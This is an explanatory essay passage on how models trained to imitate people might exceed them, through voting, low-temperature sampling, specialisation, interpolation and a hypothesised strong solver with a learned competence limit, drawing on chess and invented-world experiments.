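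A model can learn an unexpected method even for a simple prediction task. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents the position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and makes comparisons by rotating such curves. Nobody could have deduced this method from the training loss, and researchers likewise have to examine a model to find out whether it predicts people by reasoning as they do or in some other way.

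### People against models at next-token prediction

By 2022, even small language models were better than people at predicting the next token, the task the models are trained on. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which 60 people read random passages of web text one token at a time and guessed each token before seeing it. Across 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 56% on the same data. A model with only 125 million parameters, tiny even by 2022 standards, beat every participant. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

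The participants were at a disadvantage because many tokens are fragments of words and they had not studied how the models divide text. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They were unsure how much of the change came from removing fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

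Models are trained on logarithmic loss, not on the number of correct guesses. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a passage, so in a second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one generated by a small GPT-2 model. Participants rated how likely one of the two was to be real, choosing from 11 percentages from 1% to 99%. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a person's loss over the whole vocabulary, and it was worse than that of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

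This estimate is rough because it rests on 120 passages and assumes everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. People are also bad at stating how sure they are, which raises their estimated loss. Even so, both experiments gave the same ranking. A widely repeated figure that put people well ahead of GPT-3 came from an extrapolation far beyond the available data, and Shlegeris and colleagues rejected it.

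The same small models wrote far less coherent text than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect how well the text reads. Web text also contains more names and facts than anyone can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted better than people partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. So a model can beat people at predicting text and still be worse than them at most things people use text for.

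### A perfect predictor of weak players

Even a model that acquired great ability might not show it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game, with engine games and games by cheats removed. The model would use its computing power to predict what a player such as Magnus Carlsen would do in a given position. That takes a deep understanding of chess, but titotal expected Stockfish to beat the model easily, because Stockfish searches for the best move rather than the one a human would play. The effect is clearer with weaker players, since a perfect predictor of beginners, sampled at temperature 1, blunders as often as they do.

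Tom Shlomi replied that the prompt can change this. If the records state the winner before listing the moves, the operator can begin with a line saying that White wins. Suppose that amateurs playing White find the best move at some critical point in 40% of games. They go on to win 60% of the games in which they find it and 40% of the games in which they don't. Among the games that White won, the share with the best move is

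$$\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{0.4\times 0.6+0.6\times 0.4}=0.5$$

The prompt raises the frequency of the best move from 40% to 50% without new training. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play this way. titotal did not rule out that a future model might beat the best human like this, but thought it would still be matching patterns in human games, a limit that Stockfish doesn't have. In the amateur example, the prompt helps only because good moves are correlated with wins in the records. It does little for moves that no player in the data understood well enough to exploit.

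### Exact copies

Yudkowsky made a related claim in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, an earlier critique of a plan to train AI systems to imitate people who have help from AI. He argued that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that could defeat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku would be easier to build than one whose games scholars could not tell from his, because there are many ways to play as well as Shusaku but few, perhaps only one, to play indistinguishably from him. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitation requires all of the calculator's abilities in addition to the person's own.

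If this is right, a system may become better than people at a task well before it can copy them exactly. But a system that can't copy people exactly can also be worse than them. In an example from Christiano's *Against mimicry*, trying to imitate makes a robot useless. The person teaching it to stack blocks succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over just as the person does.

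A robot that always knocks the blocks over matches the person's behaviour in 5% of trials. One that always stacks them slowly never matches it, because the person never works slowly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the robot's behaviour rather than the person's, gives the same ranking. It is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, for the robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly. By both measures, constant failure is the best available imitation of a competent person. Slow, successful stacking scores worse, even though the person wants it, because the person never does it.

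### Where the optimisation comes from

Christiano distinguished two ways a language model could arrive at a good answer to a hard problem. In one, the model contains an optimiser, a process that searches for good answers, and uses it to work out what a person would say, so the optimiser is upstream of the imitation. In the other, the model has learned to copy the steps people take when they solve problems, which work for the same reason they work for people, so the optimisation is downstream of the imitation.

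A chess model with the optimiser upstream would calculate the strongest moves and then estimate which of them a given player is likely to find. With the optimisation downstream, it would reproduce the comments of a player thinking aloud, and the move would follow from those comments. *Against mimicry* allows for the upstream version, suggesting that a planning algorithm might help to predict a person's plan. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes something closer to the downstream version, arguing that because human decisions come from planning, a competent imitator should end up with an approximate copy of the planning process.

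Christiano proposed a test in which a model predicts how a news story will turn out, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human thought. He expected each method to be better in some respects, since models have absorbed knowledge about news stories that people can't put into words. But he thought imitating human reasoning was more useful for most economically valuable tasks.

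He therefore judged that the optimisation in the language models of the time was mostly downstream. It was much easier to get them to solve problems well by having them imitate a person solving a problem than by giving them text they could predict only by solving it themselves. Papadopoulos and colleagues' result on primes fits this judgement, although their model was small and was trained only on strings of numbers.

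Christiano agreed that a model close to perfect prediction would have its optimiser upstream and would gain almost nothing from following human reasoning steps. But he expected AI to transform the economy well before that point, so he considered the balance between upstream optimisation and following human steps an empirical question. He saw each more capable model that still worked mainly by copying human reasoning as weak evidence that the shift away from copying would come later than others had predicted.

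Another participant in the discussion expected the optimiser to move upstream sooner. Human brains are so complicated that learning their behaviour detail by detail is inefficient. A sufficiently sophisticated model could take a shortcut by reasoning about why brains are as they are, for instance from their evolutionary history. The participant expected the move to happen before AI can do any task that requires equally sophisticated reasoning, but couldn't name a concrete milestone that would test the prediction.

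Superhuman behaviour could appear before that change. Speed alone could make a copy of human reasoning superhuman, as in Cohen's household proposal, and Christiano noted that a system could also plan against its own model of a person. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI could learn people's general methods of reasoning and then apply them with fewer mistakes.

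## How combining many people's answers can beat each of them

A model trained on many people's answers can outperform each of them without any ability that people lack. The people know different things and make different mistakes, and the model can combine their answers. Cunningham bases his five mechanisms on noise, specialisation, interpolation, different priors (starting assumptions about which patterns are likely) and tacit knowledge (what people use in judging but can't put into words). Only the first three rely on combining different people's answers.

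### Noise

Averaging cancels part of the error when people's mistakes point in different directions. Suppose three people estimate a number, each with a mean squared error of 9, and their errors are independent and centred on zero. The mean of their estimates has a mean squared error of 9/3 = 3, so a model that answers with the mean meets the weak, medium and strong standards of superhuman performance. It misses the super-strong standard, because the closest of the three guesses has an expected squared error of about 1.7 if the errors follow a bell curve. If some people are much more skilled than others, the model may also miss the strong standard, as the average guess did in the marble example, where Ana was much better than Ben and Carla.

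When an answer is simply right or wrong, a vote does the work of an average. If three people are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right when all three are or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If each of the three people is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the majority does worse than one person. Larger groups widen the gap. With eleven people, the majority is right about 92% of the time if each person is right 70% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A vote can only select an answer that someone gave, so it can't get a question right when nobody in the group does.

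An imitator can get a similar effect by lowering the temperature. A trained model's scores are the logarithms of its learned probabilities, up to a constant, so a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that learned a 70/30 split between the right answer and a wrong one is right 70% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.5 it is right

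$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 84.5\%$$

of the time. That is the accuracy you would get by asking two random people, discarding their answers if they disagree, and trying again with another pair. A 40/60 split falls to about 31%. (The formula that Zhang and colleagues print puts the probabilities where the scores should be, which would give 69% instead of 84.5%. Their proofs aren't affected, because they concern temperatures close to zero, where both versions pick the most probable answer.)

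The 40% case turns out badly because there are only two answers, so everyone who is wrong gives the same one. Suppose instead that two chess players each find the best move 40% of the time. When they miss it, the first plays bad move A and the second plays bad move B. A model trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 40% and each bad move 30%. The best move is the most probable one, although each player usually misses it. The model plays it 47% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 90% at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner in a hall full of weak players who always plays the move that most of them shout.

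Their main theorem is that the model beats its best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if and only if choosing the most probable answer every time would beat that demonstrator.

Zhang and colleagues prove that even with only one teacher, a model can surpass that teacher if the teacher knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random instead. If there are ten possible answers and the teacher picks at random 20% of the time, the teacher is right 82% of the time, and a model sampled at a temperature near zero is right every time.

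### The chess experiments

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained models on games from Lichess, a free chess site where player ratings centre on roughly 1500. The full collection held about a billion games that people played between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model, called a ChessFormer, had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game character by character. The training text included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

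The models then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had first rated those levels on Lichess, at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. They varied the models' temperature from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, well above any player in their data. At temperature 1 neither exceeded its cap, as the theory predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

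To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played by the weakest players' model at temperature 0.001 and compared each move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1 in the same position. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions it added more than 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that a vote would remove.

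Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a player rated 1000 does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes them. Voting would then improve the 1000-rated player but do little for the 1500-rated one. As evidence, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied most with the cap at 1000 and least with the cap at 1500.

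That is only weak support. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endings. Good players may also agree more often because they see the same good move rather than because they share a mistake. And since all three models ended up near 1500, the limit could come from the models, which were small and played without a board.

Maia, an earlier set of nine chess programs, shows a similar pattern. Each version was trained on games by players within a narrow band of ratings. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that each version plays above the level of its training games. They compared the weakest version to a committee whose members' mistakes average out. That version's rating of about 1500 prompted Zhang and colleagues' research. But the strongest version doesn't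 fit the claim, because its Lichess rating has been below that of the players it copies.

| Model | Players in the training data | Rating in play |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | up to 1000 | about 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | up to 1300 | about 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | up to 1500 | no higher than its players |
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1510 (Lichess, rapid games) |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1751 (Lichess, rapid games) |

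Temperature has a similar effect outside this experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), an image-generating model that draws its move on a chessboard solved more puzzles when the researchers took its most likely move than when they took a single sample. Neither result compares a model with the people who produced its data, so neither is another example of transcendence.

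Variety in the data doesn't always help, either. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) describes robots that learned from demonstrations at five levels of variety. On one task, the success rate rose and then fell as the movements became more varied, and on tasks the robot had already mastered, extra variety mostly hurt performance. These demonstrations differed in the path of the movement, not in their mistakes, and voting works only when the mistakes vary.

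### An invented world

Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world in which they could control how far experts' errors overlapped, which nobody can do with chess players. They wrote both the facts and the errors. The world had about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by some 54,500 facts, and its names were made up so that the language models they trained couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere. Each simulated expert believed a mix of true and false claims, and wrote short paragraphs stating both as true. The researchers distinguished three ways for a model to beat every expert, which they called skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. These correspond closely to Cunningham's first three mechanisms.

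Denoising works only if the experts don't share the same errors. Here each expert's false beliefs were random, and all experts wrote about everything. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The correct name could still be the most common answer because the wrong answers were spread over many names. In a yes-or-no vote, experts who were wrong 80% of the time would usually outvote those who were right. With fewer experts, the errors were spread less evenly and accuracy was lower.

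### Specialisation

People also tend to write about what they know. Cunningham points out that a model asked about insects will answer roughly as entomologists do, because they wrote much of the text on insects. So the people who answer each kind of question aren't a random sample. The proof that an imitator at temperature 1 can't beat its best demonstrator assumes that they are, and therefore doesn't apply here.

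Take a lawyer who is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor with the reverse record. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If each wrote half the answers on both subjects, a model that copies them at temperature 1 scores 70% too. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal answers and the doctor 80% of the medical ones, the model's score on each subject is

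$$0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.82$$

It beats both of them without a lower temperature. If they had each written mostly about the other's subject, it would score 58%.

Abreu and colleagues give a general condition for two experts $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the expected score of $a$ on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the probability that an answer to $x$ in the data came from $a$. At temperature 1, the model can beat both experts only if, on average over the test,

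$$E\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

This condition means that the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who answers it. In the example, the average is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because if the lawyer were better at both subjects, every answer from the doctor would pull the model's score below the lawyer's.

Sampling at a low temperature increases the benefit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass a set of experts who each know one area perfectly and guess at random elsewhere. With three experts and ten possible answers per question, each expert is right 40% of the time on a test that covers all three areas equally. A model that imitates all three also gives the right answer a 40% probability, but it gives each of the nine wrong answers less than 7%. Its accuracy is therefore 80% at temperature 0.5 and approaches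 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the fictional facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert good knowledge of some groups. A setting $\alpha$ controlled how closely experts kept to the groups they knew. An expert who knew a share $s$ of a group wrote down each of its facts with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert who knew 1% of a group would write about 1% of it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the same expert would write about 21% of it, nearly all of it wrong. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, but the model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to what they knew. Its accuracy fell as experts wrote more about groups they knew little about.

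People also write about things they don't know. Cunningham gives astrology, conspiracy theories and partisan politics as subjects where the people who write most may know least, so a model that imitates them could do worse than the average person. He also expects that if specialists write down guesses about everything, the model would learn something like the average of their beliefs and be less accurate on questions that one of them could answer.

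Specialisation can easily meet the strong standard, since no one is an expert in everything. A model that always gave the answer of the best-informed person on each question would exactly equal the super-strong threshold. To do better than that person on any question, it would need something other than specialisation.

### Interpolation

Sometimes a model can work out an answer that none of its demonstrators knew. Suppose a shop sells a computer with a choice of screen and memory. Ana has seen prices of 1,000 for a large screen with extra memory and 800 for a small screen with extra memory. Ben has also seen the first price, and he has seen 850 for a large screen with standard memory. Neither can work out the price of a small screen with standard memory, because Ana doesn't know what the extra memory adds and Ben doesn't know what the large screen adds. A model trained on the prices they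 wrote down can infer that the large screen adds 200 and the extra memory adds 150, so a computer with a small screen and standard memory costs 650.

This is a version of an example in Cunningham's mathematical model, and it meets the super-strong standard. It assumes that the price is a sum of separate parts. If the shop discounts one combination, that assumption still fits the data from Ana and Ben just as well, but the answer is wrong.

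Cunningham hadn't found a clear question that a language model could answer and no person could. His closest examples were tasks like writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a television episode. He also mentioned that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text. It could presumably state facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. But someone writing in another language probably knew those facts, so the model would be combining a language with a known fact without discovering anything new.

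Abreu and colleagues built questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask which award a film's writer had won, when one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew the writer's awards. The training data contained the individual facts, along with two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. The team used a larger model for this test, with one billion parameters, and it learned the individual facts almost perfectly.

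The model had much more trouble combining facts from different experts. After training on all 80,000 available two-step examples, it answered 34% of the questions that required this, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as always naming the most common award. Accuracy was lower with fewer examples. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, but varying the wording of the two-step examples made no difference.

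The model did best, with accuracy above 60%, when it wrote down the intermediate step, here the name of the film's writer, before answering. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalisation into selection, because each step is then a question that some expert in the data could answer. Much of what looks like new knowledge may therefore come from answering two ordinary questions in a row.

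The paper explains why a model would learn to combine facts by assuming that it tends to learn the rule with the smaller table to memorise. Memorising two-step answers takes one entry per example. Combining single facts takes one entry per fact, plus a fixed amount of extra space for the combining rule. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, combining should need the smaller table unless that fixed amount is large, yet the model failed on most of the questions. The assumption may help predict which rule a model tends towards, but it is a poor guide to how well a real model learns that rule.

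### Different priors and tacit knowledge

The fourth mechanism can work with a single demonstrator. It underlies Cunningham's Venus example, in which a model whose prior favours cycles could find a pattern that astronomers had missed. Such a model could meet the super-strong standard if the cycle is real, but its prior would make it worse than the astronomers if the cycle is not.

Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas outperformed experts at clinical judgements based on a few pieces of information. Those formulas suited problems with few variables, so their success is weak evidence about language models.

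Tacit knowledge helps with tasks where judging is easier than making. Most people can tell whether a poster is attractive but can't design the most attractive one. Suppose a poster has 20 features, each present or absent, so there are 1,048,576 possible designs. A model that had learned to predict people's ratings could rate every design and pick the best, which no person would have time to do. That design could be better than anything people had made, and so meet the super-strong standard, even though the model's judgement was no better than theirs.

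A model that only imitates designers would not do this unless someone added the search. Cunningham's evidence comes from a model trained on rewards to produce summaries that people would rate highly. Readers preferred its summaries to human ones 70% of the time, but Cunningham adds that the people who wrote the human summaries may have been aiming at something different.

### Errors that everyone shares

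Voting and low temperatures reduce accuracy on questions where most people make the same mistake, as they would if most people named Sydney as Australia's capital. Suppose people take a 100-question test. On 80 of the questions, 80% of people give the right answer. On the other 20, only 30% do, and the rest all give the same wrong answer.

| | People who are right | One person's expected score | Model near temperature zero |
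|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary questions | 80% | 64 | 80 |
| 20 misleading questions | 30% | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 70 | 80 |

The model gains ten points overall but gets every misleading question wrong, including those a typical person would sometimes get right. If instead everyone knew the same 70 answers and made the same mistakes on the other 30, the model would score 70 at any temperature, no matter how many such people it imitated.

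Chess players share many of their mistakes. When a player makes a terrible move, such as giving away the queen, Maia, a model from the University of Toronto research group CSSLab, predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time (CSSLab, 2020). In the positions where it does, a vote among similar players would probably choose the blunder too. Each version of Maia is also best at predicting players at its own level, so players of similar strength seem to have characteristic weaknesses as well as random lapses.

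Selection doesn't remove a shared mistake, because it needs at least one person who knows better and writes about the subject. Interpolation can go beyond every individual, but the facts it combines have to be right. If Ana and Ben had both misread the price of the computer with the large screen and extra memory as 1,100, the model would put the cheapest one at 550.

Zhang and colleagues limit their claims about chess in the same way. They write that removing errors is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert, or that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning. Abreu and colleagues also exclude what they call skill discovery from their three modes.

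## The hypothesis of a strong optimiser and a competence chooser

Voting, specialisation and interpolation all start from abilities that some demonstrator has. A model could exceed those abilities if training made it better at solving problems than any demonstrator and also gave it a mechanism that normally keeps its answers at their level. A speculative post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI alignment, proposed that imitating a great many people might produce such a model.

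People who write about arithmetic, travel or medicine mostly share the same methods and describe the same world, but they differ in what they don't know and in the mistakes they make. A model with a complete copy of every person would store the shared part many times. The shortest description of everyone's answers may be one general problem solver, plus a record of how far each kind of person falls short on each kind of task. The post described the solver as a single idealised reasoner with superhuman abilities, and the records as memorised constraints that cover people's biases, mental limits and gaps in knowledge. The solver can be called the "optimiser module". The "competence chooser" is whatever estimates how well the imitated person would do and limits the answer to that level.

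Krueger's claim that superhuman planning may be simpler than human planning rests on a similar intuition, since a description of a planner without lapses can leave them out. But the hypothesis is only about ability. Cohen and Hutter argue against hidden parts that have their own goals, whereas an optimiser module might only calculate answers.

After about a minute's thought, the post's author considered the idea not particularly likely. The only evidence was a vague analogy with another speculative hypothesis. After a second minute, the author edited the post to call the idea "somewhat more likely". The claim applies only in the limit of unlimited data and model size.

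### The analogy with double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which a model's errors on new examples fall, rise and then fall again as the model gets bigger. Suppose that 90 of 100 training examples follow a simple rule and the other 10 have wrong labels. A small model can learn only the rule. A model just large enough to fit all 100 examples has to distort the rule to reproduce the wrong labels, so it does worse on new examples. A much larger model can reproduce the wrong labels while leaving the rule mostly intact, so its errors on new examples fall again.

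One proposed explanation is that large models store the simplest rule for the correct examples alongside a lookup table of exceptions. In the analogy, the rule corresponds to the idealised reasoner and the exceptions to people's shortcomings.

A commenter asked why the model at the first low point isn't then more intelligent than later models with a lower loss, since it should already have learned the simple rule without the exceptions. If the analogy held exactly, some fairly small language model would reason better than its larger successors. But a general problem solver may take far more room than the rule in the example, so a small model can't hold it. The objection therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does make it harder to test, because every real model is limited in size.

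The analogy has another weakness. Randomly wrong labels follow no pattern, so a table of them doesn't help with new examples. But an imitator has to predict people's mistakes on questions it hasn't seen, such as which sums a tired clerk will get wrong, and a table of old mistakes can't do that. The competence chooser therefore has to be a general rule too, and its behaviour outside the training range depends on inductive bias as much as the solver's does.

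### Rival designs

The post's author and Joar Skalse later listed this design with several others. They thought an imitator of one person might learn something like a copy of that person, though they called even this very dubious. They then considered what a model trained on a vast collection of people might learn instead, and how each possibility would affect its response to unfamiliar prompts and to fine-tuning. They had spent less than an hour on the question and expected every design on the list to be wrong as stated.

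| Design | How it produces an answer | On unfamiliar questions | What fine-tuning could release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of separate people | Identifies the person or group behind the prompt and runs a separate model of them | Blends known people and still resembles a typical person | Little more than a slightly different person |
| Space of human types with partitioned skills | Estimates the writer's type, which determines the beliefs, knowledge and skills it uses | Blends known types, along with their limits | Little, because each type activates some abilities and suppresses others |
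| Strong solver with learned limits | Finds a good answer, then applies the limits for that person and task | May show the solver's full strength | Much of the solver's strength, perhaps quickly |
| Reasoner about people, with a superhuman model of the world | Works out what someone with certain knowledge and beliefs would write | Can handle combinations of traits that nobody in the data had | Superhuman answers, if training sets the imagined writer to be fully informed and rational |
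| Superhuman psychologist | Reasons about the subject with human methods, and separately about what the writer knows and gets wrong | Much like the reasoner about people | Much like the reasoner about people |

Skalse and his co-author did not say how the space of types would extrapolate, so that entry is an inference from the design. For the reasoner about people, they gave the example of a model whose training data contained only Christian supporters of Donald Trump, and which is then given a prompt by a Zen Buddhist who supports him. The model could still work out what follows from both sets of views and continue the text realistically.

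Fine-tuning could make both the strong solver and the reasoner about people superhuman, but they might behave differently before it. On a new kind of task, a strong solver that has memorised human limits may have no limit to apply, so it would give its best answer. A reasoner about people can estimate how someone would do on a task that nobody in the data has tried, just as you can guess a stranger would fail to multiply two 30-digit numbers in their head. Its answers would stay near the human level as long as those estimates were good.

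Yudkowsky argued against picturing a language model as a powerful simulator of people with a less intelligent part that decides which person to simulate. He thinks identifying exactly who is writing is noticeably harder than predicting that person's next word. He made the same point about objects, saying that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip is not mostly behaving like a handaxe. If he is right, much of the model's intelligence would go into the competence chooser, which estimates what people can and can't do. Such a model would be closer to the last two designs in the table.

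### Planning routes through 200 towns

An example with invented numbers shows how much the model's answers depend on the chooser. Suppose the training data contain round trips that people planned through groups of towns. Their routes are always the shortest possible for 5 towns and 6% too long for 20. The model learns a route solver and a chooser that predicts how much too long a person's route would be, and it answers with a route that is about that much too long.

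For $n$ towns, let $c(n)$ be the excess that the chooser predicts and $s(n)$ the excess of the best route that the solver can find. The excess length of the model's answer is then about

$$\max\big(s(n),\,c(n)\big)$$

The model does better than people only if both quantities are below people's own excess length.

The training data contains no problems with 200 towns. Suppose the shortest route through a particular set of 200 towns is 1,000 km, the solver can find it, and people would produce a route of 1,120 km if asked.

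| What the chooser does beyond 20 towns | Predicted excess | Model's route | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the trend as a straight line | 78% | 1,780 km | Much worse |
| Extends the trend as a flattening curve | 16% | 1,160 km | Slightly worse |
| Levels off | 6% | 1,060 km | Better |
| Has no estimate and applies no limit | None | 1,000 km | Better, and the best possible |

The straight line adds 0.4 percentage points per town:

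$$c(200)=0.4\times(200-5)=78$$

The curve adds 6 points each time the number of towns quadruples:

$$c(200)=6\times\frac{\ln(200/5)}{\ln 4}\approx 16$$

Both give exactly 0% at 5 towns and 6% at 20, so the data can't distinguish them from each other or from a chooser that levels off. This model would match people at 200 towns only by luck. With the straight line, it would give worse routes than people do, despite containing a perfect route planner.

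If the solver were weaker and its best route through 200 towns were 20% too long, the last three choosers in the table would all lead to a 1,200 km route, and the model would never beat people. Removing the limit helps only if the solver is still good on problems of that size.

### Whether training would build the solver

The loss doesn't reward ability that never affects an answer. On the 20-town records, a model that could find the shortest route but lengthens it to match human answers has no advantage over an equally accurate model that can't plan better than people. As with Yudkowsky's hard predictions, a model won't necessarily learn a strong solver just because one is possible.

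A strong solver could instead come from tasks that people do well. Most subjects have some competent people, and the model needs methods good enough to predict each of them. If it uses one solver for many subjects, it can apply the strength it gained on a task people have mastered to a task they do badly. In the example, training on the 5-town routes would build the solver, and training on the 20-town routes would teach the chooser to make its routes longer.

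How well the strength carries over depends on the method. There are only 12 different round trips through 5 towns, so a model could find the shortest one by comparing them all. Through 20 towns there are about $6\times10^{16}$, far too many to compare in the fixed number of steps a model has for each token. A method that starts with a rough route and keeps improving it would carry over much better, though both methods fit the 5-town records perfectly.

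The 20-town records could also lead the model away from a strong solver, because training scores the exact route and not just its length. Suppose 1,000 routes are about 6% too long. A model that can predict only the excess length has to spread its probability over all of them, which gives a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, per recorded route. But perhaps people usually go to the nearest town they haven't visited and end up with a long trip home. A model that copies this habit might narrow the choice to three routes, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the habit also gives the shortest route in the 5-town records, it explains all the data without a solver or a chooser.

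This agrees with Kulveit's point that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the faulty reasoning. A simple chooser that only sets a quality level works best when people's mistakes are scattered at random around good answers. If the mistakes are systematic, the chooser must also predict which ones people will make. The more detail this takes, the less space the model saves by having one shared solver.

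*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* raises a more general doubt about whether gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, favours models that search through possible answers. Search takes computation every time the model runs, and shortcuts take less where they exist. Training may therefore favour something more like a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one to determine what to do next. The post allows for exceptions in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random, where shortcuts fail and a preference for simple programs could favour search. Human writing is full of regularities, so this exception seems unlikely to apply to most of it. Route planning is somewhere in between, because town maps vary without limit but simple rules of thumb still give decent routes.

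Yudkowsky gave an argument for the solver in a November 2021 exchange with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. He argued that a model that predicts text about multiplication must have learned something that multiplies. In his view, a model that could fully predict human writing about science would likewise need an internal process that does science by forming hypotheses, detecting where they fail and adjusting them.

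But he doubted that a language model trained only on human text and then on people's ratings would reach this point. People could build on earlier skills, from spatial reasoning to making stone tools, and he saw no similar series of small steps for a model that only reads. Shah expected such training to get there eventually, but more slowly than other approaches. He expected AI in general to progress through rules of thumb that gradually become less shallow, while he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change to real planning. In Shah's view, a model could grow stronger unevenly across subjects without ever forming a single optimiser.

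In the same exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that gradient descent memorises more than natural selection does and favours simple rules less. That counts against the hypothesis, whose main appeal is that one solver with a list of limits is simpler than thousands of separate people. Even if the simplest description of human answers has this form, real training may never find it.

### Getting past the limit

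The more data there is on a task that people do badly, the better the chooser can estimate how badly they do it. A good imitator sampled at temperature 1 therefore gives roughly human answers to familiar questions, however strong its solver is. A lower temperature can remove scattered mistakes, as it did for the chess models. Otherwise, the imitator can use the solver's extra strength only on an unfamiliar task, with a prompt that implies high skill, or after further training.

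An unfamiliar task can draw out above-human performance only if it is different enough from the training tasks that the chooser's estimate is too high or missing, but similar enough that the solver still works. Planning a route through 200 towns might qualify. A task that needs a new branch of mathematics might cause both the solver and the chooser to fail.

People also have an advantage over imitators on new tasks because they can study. One participant in a related discussion believed that imitation would never handle new situations well enough in practice, if that includes matching what people learn over several years. A language model can learn a little from the text in its prompt, but the participant considered this a poor substitute for updating its parameters as it works things out. A person with six months to spend on the 200-town problem might learn better methods or write a program,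 and could then do better than a model with no limit on its answers.

A prompt could raise the chooser's estimate by suggesting that the writer is very good. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* considers a future language model given the words "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively". (The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.) The model could conceivably continue with a valid proof, even if no human in its training data could have found one.

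An announcement like that might not make the model expect a competent writer, however. Suppose that 1,000 pages in the training text claim to have a verified proof of some famous conjecture, and that only 10 of the proofs are sound. A model that has learned this should expect a faulty proof 99% of the time. If 80% of the sound proofs but only 2% of the faulty ones are laid out like a journal article, adding that layout to the prompt raises the chance of a sound proof to

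$$\frac{10\times 0.8}{10\times 0.8+990\times 0.02}=\frac{8}{27.8}\approx 29\%$$

The prompt has changed the model's estimate of the writer, but the model still can't write a proof beyond its solver. Later text can also reverse the prompt's effect. A model predicts what comes next from all the text so far, including its own output, so a clumsy first page would make a brilliant second page less likely. One user reported that GPT-3 sometimes inferred it was GPT-2, an older and weaker model, when its text began to repeat itself.

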